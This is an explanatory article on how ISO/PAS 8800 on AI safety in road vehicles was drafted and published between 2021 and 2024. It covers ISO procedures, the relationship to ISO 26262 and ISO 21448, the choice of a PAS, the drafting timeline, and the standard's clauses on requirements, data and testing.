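# The history and drafting of ISO/PAS 8800 on AI safety in road vehicles

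## ISO's committees and the car safety standards that preceded the project

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a specification for safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. A working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote it between 2021 and 2024. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a type of ISO document that needs less agreement than a full International Standard and has a limited life. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements two older car safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

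### Members, committees and experts

ISO is a network of 173 national standards bodies, one per country. Companies and individuals cannot join. Each body develops standards at home and represents its country in ISO. Germany's is DIN, and Japan's is the Japanese Industrial Standards Committee (JISC). A carmaker that wants to influence a standard usually has to work through one of these bodies or through an organisation with liaison status, such as the European suppliers' association CLEPA.

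ISO does its technical work in more than 250 committees. Technical Committee 22 (TC 22) covers road vehicles. According to *International standardization for road vehicles* (2021), a booklet from Japan's society of automotive engineers (JSAE), TC 22 reorganised itself in 2015 into 11 subcommittees, numbered SC 31 to SC 41. The workload had become uneven because electronics and software were growing fast while older technologies were not, and the countries that ran the secretariats found the burden heavy. Japan took the chair and secretariat of SC 32, which covers electrical and electronic components and general system aspects.

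SC 32 handles TC 22's cross-cutting rules for vehicle electronics, which is why ISO/PAS 8800, a document on machine learning, was developed there. The subcommittee also covers trailer connectors. In 2026, ISO lists 38 participating and 14 observing members for SC 32, and working groups on ignition equipment, cables, fuses, functional safety (WG 8), cybersecurity, driving automation (WG 13) and AI (WG 14).

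The Directives that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out the procedure. The current edition, ISO/IEC (2026), is the first with a single set of rules for both organisations. The project began under earlier editions, so details such as the length of a ballot may have differed.

Under these rules, each national body chooses its status in each committee. A participating member must vote on every question formally put to the committee and contribute to meetings. A member that fails to vote gets a reminder, and it becomes an observer if it does not respond satisfactorily within four weeks. Observers receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. Membership of a technical committee does not include membership of its subcommittees, so a country can be active in SC 32 and absent from the rest of TC 22.

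Working groups draft the documents. A subcommittee sets up a working group for a specific project and appoints a convenor to lead it, and the participating members and liaison organisations then name experts. An expert appointed by a participating member acts in a personal capacity, so a German engineer in WG 14 does not speak for Germany. The group works by consensus and sends recommendations to the subcommittee, where the countries vote on whether its text becomes an ISO document. A national body typically consults a mirror committee at home to settle its position; DIN's *ISO/TC 22/SC 32* names NA 052-00-32 AA as the German one. Experts are probably less independent of their national bodies in practice than on paper, since ISO/IEC recommend that they keep in close contact with the body that appointed them.

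In ISO's committees, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders judge whether the committee has reached it. They must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but the objector has no veto.

### Stages, votes and labels

Every ISO project has a four-digit stage code, defined in ISO's *International harmonized stage codes*. The first two digits give the stage, and the last two give the position within it: 00 for registration, 20 for the start of the main action, 60 for its completion, and numbers in the nineties for a decision. A code ending in 98 means the project was abandoned, and one ending in 99 means the project may proceed.

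| Stage | Document | What happens | Codes to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 Preliminary | Preliminary work item (PWI) | The committee explores a possible project | 00.60 close of review |
| 10 Proposal | New work item proposal (NP) | Participating members vote on starting the project | 10.20 ballot opens; 10.99 project approved |
| 20 Preparatory | Working draft (WD) | Experts write the text | 20.00 project registered; 20.20 study of the working draft begins |
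| 30 Committee | Committee draft (CD) | National members comment | 30.20 study begins; 30.60 comments close |
| 40 Enquiry | Draft International Standard (DIS) | All national bodies may vote | 40.20 ballot opens |
| 50 Approval | Final draft (FDIS), or draft PAS (DPAS) | Final vote | 50.20 ballot opens; 50.60 voting closes |
| 60 Publication | Published document | ISO issues the text | 60.00 under publication; 60.60 published |
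| 90 Review | Published document | The committee confirms, revises or withdraws it | 90.92 to be revised; 90.93 confirmed |
| 95 Withdrawal | Withdrawn document | The document leaves the catalogue of valid texts | 95.99 withdrawn |

The letters in the document's number change as it progresses. Once a committee approves a project, its number carries AWI, for "approved work item", until a draft circulates. Later versions carry CD, and a PAS that has reached its approval vote carries DPAS.

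The table shows the full route to an International Standard. To start, a project needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members voting and, in a committee as large as SC 32, a commitment of experts from at least five of them. At the enquiry and approval stages, the draft needs two-thirds of the votes of participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. The limit on negative votes is often the stricter condition. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, eight votes against defeat the draft, even though the 22 in favour are well above two-thirds. A PAS needs only a simple majority of the participating members voting and may skip several of the stages.

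ISO/IEC also set time limits. A preliminary work item lapses if it has not become a proposal within 24 months. A full project is automatically cancelled if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, as its cover correctly states, but some catalogue entries describe it as an International Standard. This happens because ISO's official list of status codes has wording for International Standards only. The list defines 60.60 as "International Standard published", and software that copies this text applies it to every kind of document. The online standards seller iTeh prints "6060 - International Standard published" in its entry for ISO/PAS 8800 and "6000 - International Standard under publication" in its entry for the earlier draft. Even ISO's own catalogue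 has the heading "Publicly Available Specification" above the status line "International Standard to be revised [90.92]". The Serbian standards institute's record gives the code 90.92 without the wording, along with the date 10 February 2026 and the document type. The code, date and document type are the items to rely on in any catalogue.

### Functional safety and the safety of the intended functionality

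ISO 26262, in its 2018 edition, is the main safety engineering standard for vehicle electronics. It evolved from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, according to the survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2024). It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Malfunctions can come from random hardware failures, caused by wear or radiation, for instance, or from systematic faults, which are mistakes in a design or program that recur under the same conditions.

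ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, a subject known as the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, summarises SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification of what the vehicle should do or limits in how well its components perform. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

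ISO 26262 offers an established way of handling random hardware faults. For example, a car might use a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians and brake for them. If a memory cell in the processor failed, the network's output could go blank and the car might not brake for a man on a crossing. To handle such faults, engineers estimate how often they occur, add checks that catch them, such as error-correcting memory or a duplicate computation, and decide what the car should do when a check detects one. The standard would also apply if a programmer had swapped two image coordinates by mistake, because the fault would be in the software and a correction would remove it.

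On another evening, every chip works and the program runs as its developers wrote it. The sun is low behind the man and he is holding a large umbrella. The network gives the shape too low a score to count as a pedestrian, so the car again does not brake. This miss falls under SOTIF because it comes from a performance limit in the detector. The low sun and the umbrella together are the triggering condition. Because nothing is broken, engineers look for such conditions in advance, test the car in scenarios that contain them, and then improve the detector, add a radar or restrict the circumstances in which the function operates.

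### Why a trained model fits neither standard well

The division is clear as long as people determine what the system does. Under ISO 26262, engineers break a safety requirement down into smaller ones, allocate each to a component, and can then check the component against it. Nobody can write such a requirement to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Developers instead collect labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the labels well enough. The network's behaviour therefore comes from the data. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, and even if it has no faults, reading its code would not show a reviewer how the network responds to a pedestrian carrying an umbrella.

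Ramesh makes the same complaint in *Overview of Emerging Safety Standards*, a slide deck from General Motors' research arm. The functional-safety process assumes traditional development, while machine learning supplies "hardly any requirements" and adds training and test datasets that need their own safety work. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) add in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that most trained models are largely opaque, so engineers cannot establish by inspection or formal proof that a model meets its safety requirements.

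Residual error is another problem. Suppose the detector finds 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians in a test set. No instruction in the code produced the remaining miss, so developers can't fix it by editing one, as they could with an ordinary bug. They can add pictures of umbrellas and train again, but that changes weights that the other 999 detections also depend on. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular task) respecifies the model's behaviour and makes earlier validation obsolete.

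SOTIF comes closer, because it covers components that are free of faults but still not good enough. But its method relies on engineers finding the triggering conditions. For a lens, they can use physics to identify conditions such as glare, fog and dirt. A neural network can fail on combinations that nobody would think to list, especially when the scene differs from its training data, and the method is of limited help in judging whether that data was adequate. Ullrich and colleagues endorse an earlier analysis which found that neither functional safety nor SOTIF sufficiently addresses the problems specific to AI. They add that automotive standards addressed data far less explicitly than general AI standards did. They still see some use in the old framework, and they expect the move to data-driven assurance to be gradual because existing safety standards already mix performance with safety.

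Developers can stay within ISO 26262 by not trusting the AI model. Skoglund and colleagues describe a "safety cage", a simple conventional monitor that can overrule a complex AI component. Their example is a network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. A monitor watches voltage and temperature and can block the estimate before an error leads to thermal runaway, so the strictest requirements fall on a part that engineers know how to verify. The monitor must be able to catch every dangerous failure of the model; otherwise some safety requirements stay with the network. For the battery, voltage and temperature give the monitor independent evidence of the worst danger. The pedestrian detector is harder to monitor, because the monitor would itself have to be good at detecting pedestrians to reliably tell when the network had missed one.

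### Guidance on machine learning by 2021

Safety researchers had described the problem before SC 32 took it up. In February 2020, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues called for new assurance methods specific to machine learning in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. They warned that some vision algorithms might be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for vehicle safety. They also complained of duplicate and sometimes misaligned standards for autonomous vehicles, and asked standards bodies to minimize the overlap.

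The standards bodies themselves offered little guidance on AI. ISO 21448 has a short annex, D.2, on the implications of machine learning, but ISO did not publish it as an International Standard until 2022. ISO/TR 4804, published in 2020, covered the safety and cybersecurity of automated driving systems, but not AI in other parts of the car, such as the battery estimator. It was also a Technical Report, which under the ISO/IEC rules may not contain requirements or recommendations.

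The broadest text, ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI systems, was still in preparation in March 2023, when Simkin expected it to be published that spring. It came from outside the car industry. The Indian standards body BIS lists the joint working group on the subject between the ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI and an IEC subcommittee responsible for system aspects. Simkin describes three uses within the report's scope: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The first edition of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is dated January 2024 and is also a Technical Report. A successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to go further, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part of that series as guidance.

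Carmakers were using machine learning before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. Ramesh notes that General Motors' Super Cruise driver-assistance system used a Mobileye camera with a machine-learning function, and that manufacturers and suppliers were working from their own internal guidelines.

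## The 2021 proposal, Working Group 14 and the choice of a PAS

The project to write AI guidance specifically for cars began with a new work item proposal, ISO/TC 22 N 4142. BSI's *ISO/NP PAS 8800 Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a web page where the British standards body invited comments, reproduces the proposal's scope and purpose. The page is undated and does not name the proposer.

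### Proposal N 4142

The proposers wanted guidance specific to the car industry on safety-related functions that use AI or machine learning. General guidance such as TR 5469 has to suit any industry, while car engineers already organise their work around ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The proposal therefore called for safety principles compatible with both standards. A single document would cover malfunctioning behaviour, which ISO 26262 addresses, and insufficient performance, which ISO 21448 addresses.

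The scope covers the whole development and deployment lifecycle. A team building a pedestrian detector would have to decide how often the detector may miss a person and at what distance, check whether the training images include enough people in poor light, and add protection such as a second sensor. The team would also examine its tools, test the detector and use the evidence to build an assurance argument, a structured case that the system meets its safety requirements.

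The proposers wrote that ISO 26262 had "gaps" in two areas, the safe implementation of AI components and support processes such as tool qualification. The public text lists no other gaps. Tool qualification means showing that engineers can trust their development software, because a faulty compiler or test program can introduce or hide errors. Machine learning makes this harder. If a labelling program consistently drew the boxes around pedestrians too high, the network would learn the mistake, and a review of the car's code would not reveal it.

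The proposers wanted to harmonise the concepts in the annexes of ISO 21448 with those in the annexes of ISO/TR 4804, the 2020 report on automated driving. They then wanted to extend these concepts with guidance on the safety-related properties of AI and on how to create evidence for them. They did not write of gaps in ISO 21448. Ramesh, whose slides describe a later draft, identifies the relevant ISO 21448 text as Annex D.2.

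The proposal also required the new document to build on TR 5469. That report was not finished until January 2024, so for most of the project the car experts were working from a text that could still change.

The document was not to be restricted to specific AI techniques or vehicle functions. A text about neural networks for automated driving would probably have been easier to write, but it would have left out the battery estimator in an ordinary electric car. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI regulation and AI standardization*, a page from the Munich research institute that employed the project's leader, gives the technical reason that other kinds of AI are easier to understand than neural networks and in many cases suit safety functions better. The page's example of a use outside automated driving is tuning the chassis to the road surface. This breadth probably makes the document less detailed, since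 a rule that has to fit both a small decision tree and a large neural network cannot be very specific about either.

### Registration and the presentation to the UN

The project entered SC 32's work programme on 10 September 2021. SLBS's *ISO/AWI PAS 8800 Road Vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry from Saint Lucia's standards bureau, gives that date with stage code 20.00, and DIN's *Road vehicles* gives it as the project's start. The Saint Lucian entry repeats the scope of N 4142 word for word, so the proposers apparently got the scope they asked for.

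Under the rules in force in 2021, a PAS had to go through the ordinary proposal procedure, so national members must have voted on N 4142 before that day. No public record gives the date of the vote, its result or the countries that offered experts. It is also unclear which committee voted, because the number N 4142 belongs to the document series of TC 22, the parent committee, but the project went to SC 32. JSAE's *Road Vehicle Standardization 2021* (2021) records 36 participating members in TC 22 and 29 in SC 32 at the end of November 2021.

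No public document dates work on the project to 2020 either. In February 2021, GRVA, the United Nations working party that prepares regulations on automated and connected vehicles, set aside time for standards organisations to present their work on AI in road vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an index of the papers for that agenda item, lists nothing on PAS 8800. This is weak evidence that the project did not yet exist, since ISO's experts could have been discussing it before they were ready to present it.

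ISO (2021) submitted a presentation on PAS 8800 dated 24 September, two weeks after registration, and an ISO expert introduced it at GRVA's online session of 27 September to 1 October. GRVA noted the link with its own discussion of AI, which was also at an early stage, and agreed to receive updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence in vehicles* (2021), GRVA put off further discussion of AI until its secretariat and officers had prepared an informal document.

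ISO (2021) presented ISO/TS 5083, its project on automated driving, at the same session. GlobalAutoRegs also lists the draft of ISO 21448 and a report on WG 8's work among the papers, so the UN regulators could see how ISO was dividing up the subject. This division mattered to them in practice because UN vehicle rules draw on ISO documents. For example, JSAE notes that the interpretation document for UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity refers to the standard ISO/SAE 21434 and to ISO/PAS 5112, a specification from SC 32.

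### Working Group 14

The date on which SC 32 set up WG 14 is not public, but SC 32 probably numbered the group after September 2021. JSAE's list of SC 32 projects for that month has "Under development" in place of a group number for PAS 8800, and its list of the subcommittee's groups stops at WG 13. GRVA's session report mentions an ISO working group that was already developing the specification, but the experts may have started before their group had a number, or the UN report may have used the term loosely. DIN's record names WG 14 alongside the start date of 10 September, but DIN could have added the name later.

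Simon Burton led the group. Fraunhofer IKS's *Portrait of Simon Burton* (2023) describes him as the head of ISO's international expert group and says he combined research on verifying safety-critical software with 20 years in the car industry. In his last industry post, as director of vehicle systems safety at the supplier Bosch, he worked on strategy for safe automated driving. He became a visiting professor at the University of York in 2019 and joined Fraunhofer IKS in September 2020, a year before ISO registered the project. At the institute he studied how to show that a function based on machine learning is safe despite residual errors in the model, a problem close to the one ISO's group took on.

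Fraunhofer IKS writes that the group developed the document "under the auspices" of the institute. Formally, the group answered to SC 32, and the institute contributed by having its employee, Burton, lead it. Burton has since left for a chair in systems safety at York. He appears to still be convenor, though no public ISO page confirms it. AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, gives him that title in a profile that cites work from 2026.

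ISO does not publish the group's membership, and other sources identify only a few participants. Ramesh lists PAS 8800 among the projects his group at General Motors took part in. In *Safety as a commitment to people*, Hengl interviews Moritz Schneider, a functional safety expert at BMW who takes part in WG 14 and has been convenor of WG 8 since late 2025. Large carmakers were therefore involved, but there are too few names to determine the balance between carmakers, suppliers, researchers and countries.

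WG 8 is responsible for ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which apply to vehicle electronics whether or not they contain AI. WG 14 took on the issues specific to AI components. According to Ramesh, ordinary hardware and software stay under the existing standards. For a pedestrian detector, protection against a failed memory cell would therefore follow ISO 26262, while the choice and checking of training images would follow PAS 8800. In practice the two overlap, because a hardware fault can also corrupt a network's output, and engineers then need both documents.

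SC 32 had created WG 13 in February 2021 to work on the safety of driving automation at level 2 and above. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed under a driver's supervision. JSAE describes the group's first project, TS 5083, as an attempt to cover the safety of the whole automated driving system, from setting safety goals to validation. TS 5083 therefore covers much that is unrelated to AI, and it excludes AI in functions that do not drive the car. Ramesh describes Annex B of TS 5083 as an adaptation of PAS 8800 for automated driving.

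Subcommittee SC 42 of the joint ISO and IEC committee JTC 1 works on AI for all industries. Simkin lists SC 42's vocabulary standard (ISO/IEC 22989) and TR 5469 under "General" and PAS 8800 under "Automotive". One example of SC 42's general work is an overview of synthetic (computer-generated) data, which a JTC 1 report on the subcommittee's April 2023 meeting lists among the newly approved projects. WG 14 could use such work but had to relate it to hazards on the road.

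### What the rules say about a PAS

The ISO/IEC Directives changed during the project. Under the 2021 rules, a PAS was a normative document, so it could set requirements, but it did not meet the criteria for a standard. It could serve as an intermediate specification before a full International Standard, and a committee could propose one from the outset if it wanted to "deliver content quickly to the market". The January 2024 edition, in force when SC 32 voted on the final text, permits a PAS "when there is an urgent market need". A committee may write one as a preliminary document, adopt one from an outside organisation, or publish one after a draft has failed a vote for a stronger type of document.

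In the 2024 edition, the only compulsory stage for a PAS is an eight-week approval vote, decided by simple majority. The working draft and committee draft stages are optional. If the committee wants to make more than editorial changes after the vote, it must hold another. The 2024 rules also relaxed the threshold for starting a PAS project to a simple majority, but too late to affect N 4142.

A PAS is valid for up to three years, and ISO can extend it once, for up to three more. When that period ends, the committee must convert it into another type of normative document, with or without changes, or ISO withdraws it automatically. To make it an International Standard, the committee normally puts the updated text to an enquiry vote. If the changes are large, it first consults its members on a committee draft.

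The main types of ISO document compare as follows under the 2024 rules.

| Document | Content | Vote needed for publication | Maximum life |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Can set requirements | 12-week enquiry vote, then an 8-week approval vote if the text changes technically; two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | No limit; review at least every five years |
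| Technical Specification | Can set requirements | 8 weeks; two-thirds of participating members voting | Six years recommended |
| Publicly Available Specification | Can set requirements | 8 weeks; simple majority of participating members voting | Six years |
| Technical Report | Information only | 8 weeks; simple majority of participating members voting | No limit |

If all 29 of SC 32's participating members in 2021 had voted for or against a text, and nobody else had voted, a PAS would have needed 15 votes in favour, a Technical Specification 20 and an International Standard 22.

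The British Standards Institution (BSI) uses the same abbreviation for a different kind of document. BSI's *Guide to participating in the development of a PAS* explains that one or more interested organisations typically sponsor the work. BSI then hires a technical author, convenes a steering group of stakeholders and runs a public consultation, under the rules in *PAS 0:2022* (2022). An ISO/PAS has no such sponsor, and national bodies vote on its approval.

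### Why SC 32 may have chosen a PAS

The title of N 4142 already includes "PAS", so the committee did not fall back on this form after failing to agree on a standard. The published part of the proposal does not explain the choice, and neither do Fraunhofer IKS or Ramesh in their accounts of the project, so any explanation has to be inferred from the rules and the circumstances.

Of the possible reasons for choosing a PAS, speed fits the rules best. Participants saw a need for the document. Fraunhofer IKS writes that a standard focused on AI and safety had been missing, and Ramesh complains of a lack of guidelines for developing and validating AI systems. But if SC 32 wanted a quick result, it did not get one, as ISO published the document in December 2024, 39 months after registration. The lighter rules for a PAS shorten the voting but do little to reduce the time experts need to work out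 what to write.

The immaturity of the field is a less convincing reason on its own, because the Directives offer the Technical Specification for subjects "still under development", and WG 13 was using that form for automated driving. A PAS can pass with fewer votes than a Technical Specification, which is an advantage when methods are unsettled. It is unknown whether anyone in SC 32 considered this.

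The choice of a PAS may also have been partly habit. JSAE's list for September 2021 shows two other PAS projects in the subcommittee, one on cybersecurity audits and one on reusing existing software in safety-related applications.

A plan to convert the document later is plausible because SC 32 had just done the same with SOTIF. ISO published ISO/PAS 21448 in 2019. By September 2021, WG 8 had a full standard at the enquiry stage, and ISO 21448 followed in 2022. BSI slides (2022) list ISO 21448 as a published British standard and PAS 8800 as a newly approved project. N 4142 referred to ISO 21448 as an existing standard when only the PAS was in print, which suggests that a PAS could carry much of a standard's authority among car safety engineers. The precedent does not prove that SC 32 planned the same for AI, and the published purpose of N 4142 does not mention a later International Standard.

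There is a reasonable case against choosing a PAS. In a committee of 29, a PAS can pass over the objections of 14 countries, possibly including the home countries of large carmakers. The rules also allow competing specifications on the same subject, so a PAS cannot settle a dispute over method as firmly as a standard can. A PAS may not conflict with an existing International Standard, so WG 14 could fill gaps it found in ISO 26262 but could not overrule it. The Directives note that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives International Standards a special status, and a government that based a rule on a PAS would probably have a weaker claim to that status. Regulators do not necessarily avoid such documents, however, since the UN's cybersecurity guidance refers to ISO/PAS 5112.

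ISO/PAS 8800 reaches the end of its initial three years in December 2027, and an extension could keep it valid until December 2030 at the latest. This short life is awkward for an industry that develops cars over several years and then supports them for many more. A supplier that rebuilt its development process around the 2024 text might have to revise that process for a successor before the first car reached production.

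## From working drafts to publication, 2021–2024

In early 2023, WG 14 planned to finish within about a year. Undated slides by Ramesh, the General Motors participant, list the remaining steps month by month. They schedule the approval vote for January and February 2024, so the earlier months must be in 2023. In a presentation on 13 March 2023, Simkin said the text was at the "internal draft stage" and expected publication by March 2024.

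| Step | Plan in early 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Already complete | 10 September 2021 |
| Second working draft: writing | February–March 2023 | No public date |
| Second working draft: comments and updates | April–July 2023 | No public date |
| Committee draft: comments | August–September 2023 | No public date |
| Committee draft: updates | October–November 2023 | Complete by 6 August 2024 |
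| Approval vote | January–February 2024 | 21 August–16 October 2024 |
| Publication | By March 2024 | 13 December 2024 |

The vote closed seven and a half months late, and ISO published the document eight and a half months after the end of March 2024. The process took 1,190 days, or three years and three months, from ISO's registration of the project to publication.

The delay arose before the vote. Simkin's description suggests that the group was still on schedule in March 2023. DIN's project page confirms that a committee draft existed but gives no date for it, so it is unclear whether the experts finished that draft late or resolving the national members' comments took longer than planned. Voting lasted the standard eight weeks, and publication followed about eight weeks later.

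No public document explains the delay. One possible cause is the late completion of TR 5469, which came out in January 2024, the month WG 14 had planned to start its vote. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 refers to a specific clause of the 2024 edition, so the experts probably had to check their text against the final report. Comments on a draft of roughly 170 pages could account for the seven months this leaves unexplained, but this is a guess.

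A deadline may also have influenced the date of the vote, which opened 20 days before the third anniversary of the project's registration. The current Directives set a 36-month limit for reaching the approval stage, but it is not known whether the same limit applied to this project in 2024 or whether anyone in SC 32 was concerned about it. The seller iTeh's copy of ISO's publication record gives a later due date of 10 June 2025.

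### The vote and the last changes to the text

ISO moved the project to "under publication" on 17 October 2024, the day after voting closed, so the draft must have won the simple majority it needed. The vote counts, the countries that opposed the draft and their comments are not public. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article by UL Solutions, which sells training on ISO/PAS 8800, reports that experts from 17 countries helped draft the document. That figure does not show how countries voted.

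A redline dated 6 August 2024 marks the changes from the committee draft to the draft PAS. iTeh sells the full version and offers a free preview of the contents, foreword and introduction. In those pages, ISO kept the same clauses and annexes in the same order, and most of the marked changes are editorial. The editors changed "ISO 26262" to "the ISO 26262 series" in a heading and "ISO PAS 8800" to "this document" in the title of Annex A, and they repaired cross-references and web links.

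The committee draft cited TS 5083, WG 13's specification for automated driving, as a 2024 document. The draft PAS left the year blank and included a note that TS 5083 was still in preparation. WG 14 thus went ahead without waiting for the delayed specification, although the two texts refer to each other. The free pages are not enough to rule out larger changes to the requirements inside the clauses.

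ISO made further changes between the vote and publication. The draft's introduction listed parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262 as the parts the document adapts, while the published introduction refers to the whole series. In the title of Annex B, an example of an assurance argument, "an AI-based vehicle function" became "an AI system". The new title is narrower, since a vehicle function such as braking also includes brakes and ordinary software. Under the PAS rules, any non-editorial change would have required another vote, so ISO presumably classed both as editorial.

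### How the scope changed

The scope changed much more between the 2021 proposal and publication than the redline would suggest.

| Subject | Proposal, 2021 | Published document, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | Insufficient performance and malfunctioning behaviour | Output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors |
| Vehicles | Road vehicles | Series-production road vehicles except mopeds; no unique systems in special vehicles |
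| AI methods | No restriction to specific techniques | Mainly machine learning, without the details of specific methods |
| Software tools | Tools used to support AI | No specific guidelines for tools that use AI methods |
| AI outside the vehicle | Not mentioned | Its effects on the vehicle, but not its development |

The new wording on risk separates problems that engineers handle differently. Missing the man with the umbrella is an output insufficiency, the swapped image coordinates are a systematic error, and the failed memory cell is a random hardware error. The proposal had grouped the last two as malfunctions.

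Simkin's slides show that WG 14 had made this three-way division by March 2023, though with the terms "functional insufficiencies" and "faults". The later term "output insufficiencies" places the problem in the AI component's output, which probably makes it easier to distinguish a detector's miss from a weakness in the braking function as a whole. ISO's catalogue entry for the draft that went to the vote still carried the 2021 scope, so the catalogue does not reliably show when the wording changed.

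The narrowing to machine learning is a matter of emphasis. According to ISO, the document "focuses primarily" on machine learning and covers the principles of its established, well-understood classes. It does not cover deep neural networks in detail, for example, even though they are the usual choice for detecting pedestrians. The guidance is still not restricted to specific AI methods or vehicle functions, according to the introduction, which gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance. ISO/PAS 8800 covers this use, although ISO 21448 does not.

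Clause 15 covers confidence in the frameworks and software that engineers use to develop AI models, such as a program for training a network. The document excludes tools that themselves use AI, such as a language model that writes test cases for ordinary brake software. A labelling program that uses a neural network to draw boxes around pedestrians belongs to both groups. A team would presumably apply clause 15 to it, but without guidance specific to the AI inside it.

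### When the document applies

ISO/PAS 8800 is relevant wherever a project could foreseeably place safety requirements on an AI component, whether the AI performs the function itself or acts as a safeguard. For some simple AI technologies, ISO 26262 alone is enough.

Deciding whether a component has safety requirements can be difficult. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily they can control it. The lowest rating, QM ("quality management"), brings no safety requirements under that standard. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that engineers should evaluate safety further even after a QM rating. In their example, a perception system mistakes a similar road alongside a motorway for the motorway itself, so the car offers hands-off driving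 on a road the function cannot handle.

The functional-safety analysis rates this hazard QM, partly because the driver remains responsible. But under ISO 21448, the possible injury and the difficulty of control are enough to require a further risk assessment. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high, derive a new safety requirement, and apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the perception system. Their example shows how the document can apply to a QM component, but the result depends on a level of risk that they assumed and did not measure.

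### From the vehicle to the detector

The published document has 15 clauses on about 110 pages, followed by eight annexes that set no requirements. WG 14 did not prescribe an acceptable error rate. According to the introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee a low enough risk. The document instead sets out principles for building an assurance argument for each project, so a carmaker claiming conformity has to justify its own targets rather than reach a fixed score. Clause 5, barely a page long, covers the general requirements for claiming conformity and the relationship with the two older standards.

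*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presented a safety case for the machine-learning component of an emergency braking system while WG 14 was still drafting. A carmaker might, for example, require its own detector to miss at most one in 1,000 pedestrians who are within 50 metres and no more than 70% hidden.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not explain how to set the one-in-1,000 limit. Hazard and risk analysis covers the whole vehicle and is done under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a document such as TS 5083. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. The one-in-1,000 limit is such a target, and it depends on factors outside the detector, including how often the car meets pedestrians and whether a radar can detect those the detector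 misses.

Clause 6 connects the AI system to the rest of the car, and clause 7 sets out the AI safety life cycle. According to Skoglund and colleagues, this adapts the ISO 26262 life cycle by allocating AI safety requirements to the AI system. The camera's power supply, for example, can stay under ISO 26262 while the detector follows the new process. The work is iterative, so the team may return to its data or even to the original requirement after a bad test result.

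Clause 9 covers refining the requirement. The team has to define the conditions in which the detector must work, such as night, rain and low sun. It also considers properties such as robustness, meaning small disturbances should not change the result. The team might add that the miss rate must stay below one in 1,000 in rain as well as on average, because good results in dry weather could otherwise keep the average low even if the detector missed too much in rain.

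Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine requirements from one, that a car should use diverse sensors to confirm it is within its permitted area. One of the nine sets a minimum of 99% correct classifications and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours. Another requires a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, five a second makes 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The limit of one error in ten hours is therefore far stricter than the 99% minimum. A team should catch such a mismatch when applying the subclause on metrics and thresholds in Clause 9.

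Under clause 10, the team then chooses an architecture and development measures. For the detector, it might add a radar, which low sun does not affect, or a monitor that recognises images unlike the training data. Annex G describes many such measures. It also has a short section on "alignment of intention". *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a paper on language models in cars, notes how little space ISO/PAS 8800 gives to value alignment.

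### Data and testing

Clause 11, on data, is the longest, at about 16 pages. Ramesh's slides quote a draft requirement that developers define a life cycle for each dataset, from its requirements and design to checking and maintenance. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine safety properties for datasets under ISO/PAS 8800, including completeness, representativeness and independence. For the detector, completeness would mean having enough images of pedestrians at night and of pedestrians partly hidden behind parked cars. Independence would mean not splitting neighbouring frames of one video between the training and test data, because the test would then partly measure how well the network remembered a scene.

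Their worked example also allows up to 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden. In their tests, a correctly labelled sample at 70.0% passes, but one at 70.1% fails, as does an incorrectly labelled one at 70.0%. These tests check the labels well, but a dataset in which every pedestrian was fully visible would also pass. To support the detector's requirement, the team would need a second rule setting a minimum number of pedestrians who are, say, 50% to 70% hidden.

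Clause 12 covers verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the detector meets its requirement, and validation means checking whether that requirement achieves its purpose once the detector is in the larger system. For example, a detector could stay within its allowed miss rate and still report pedestrians too late for the car to brake in time.

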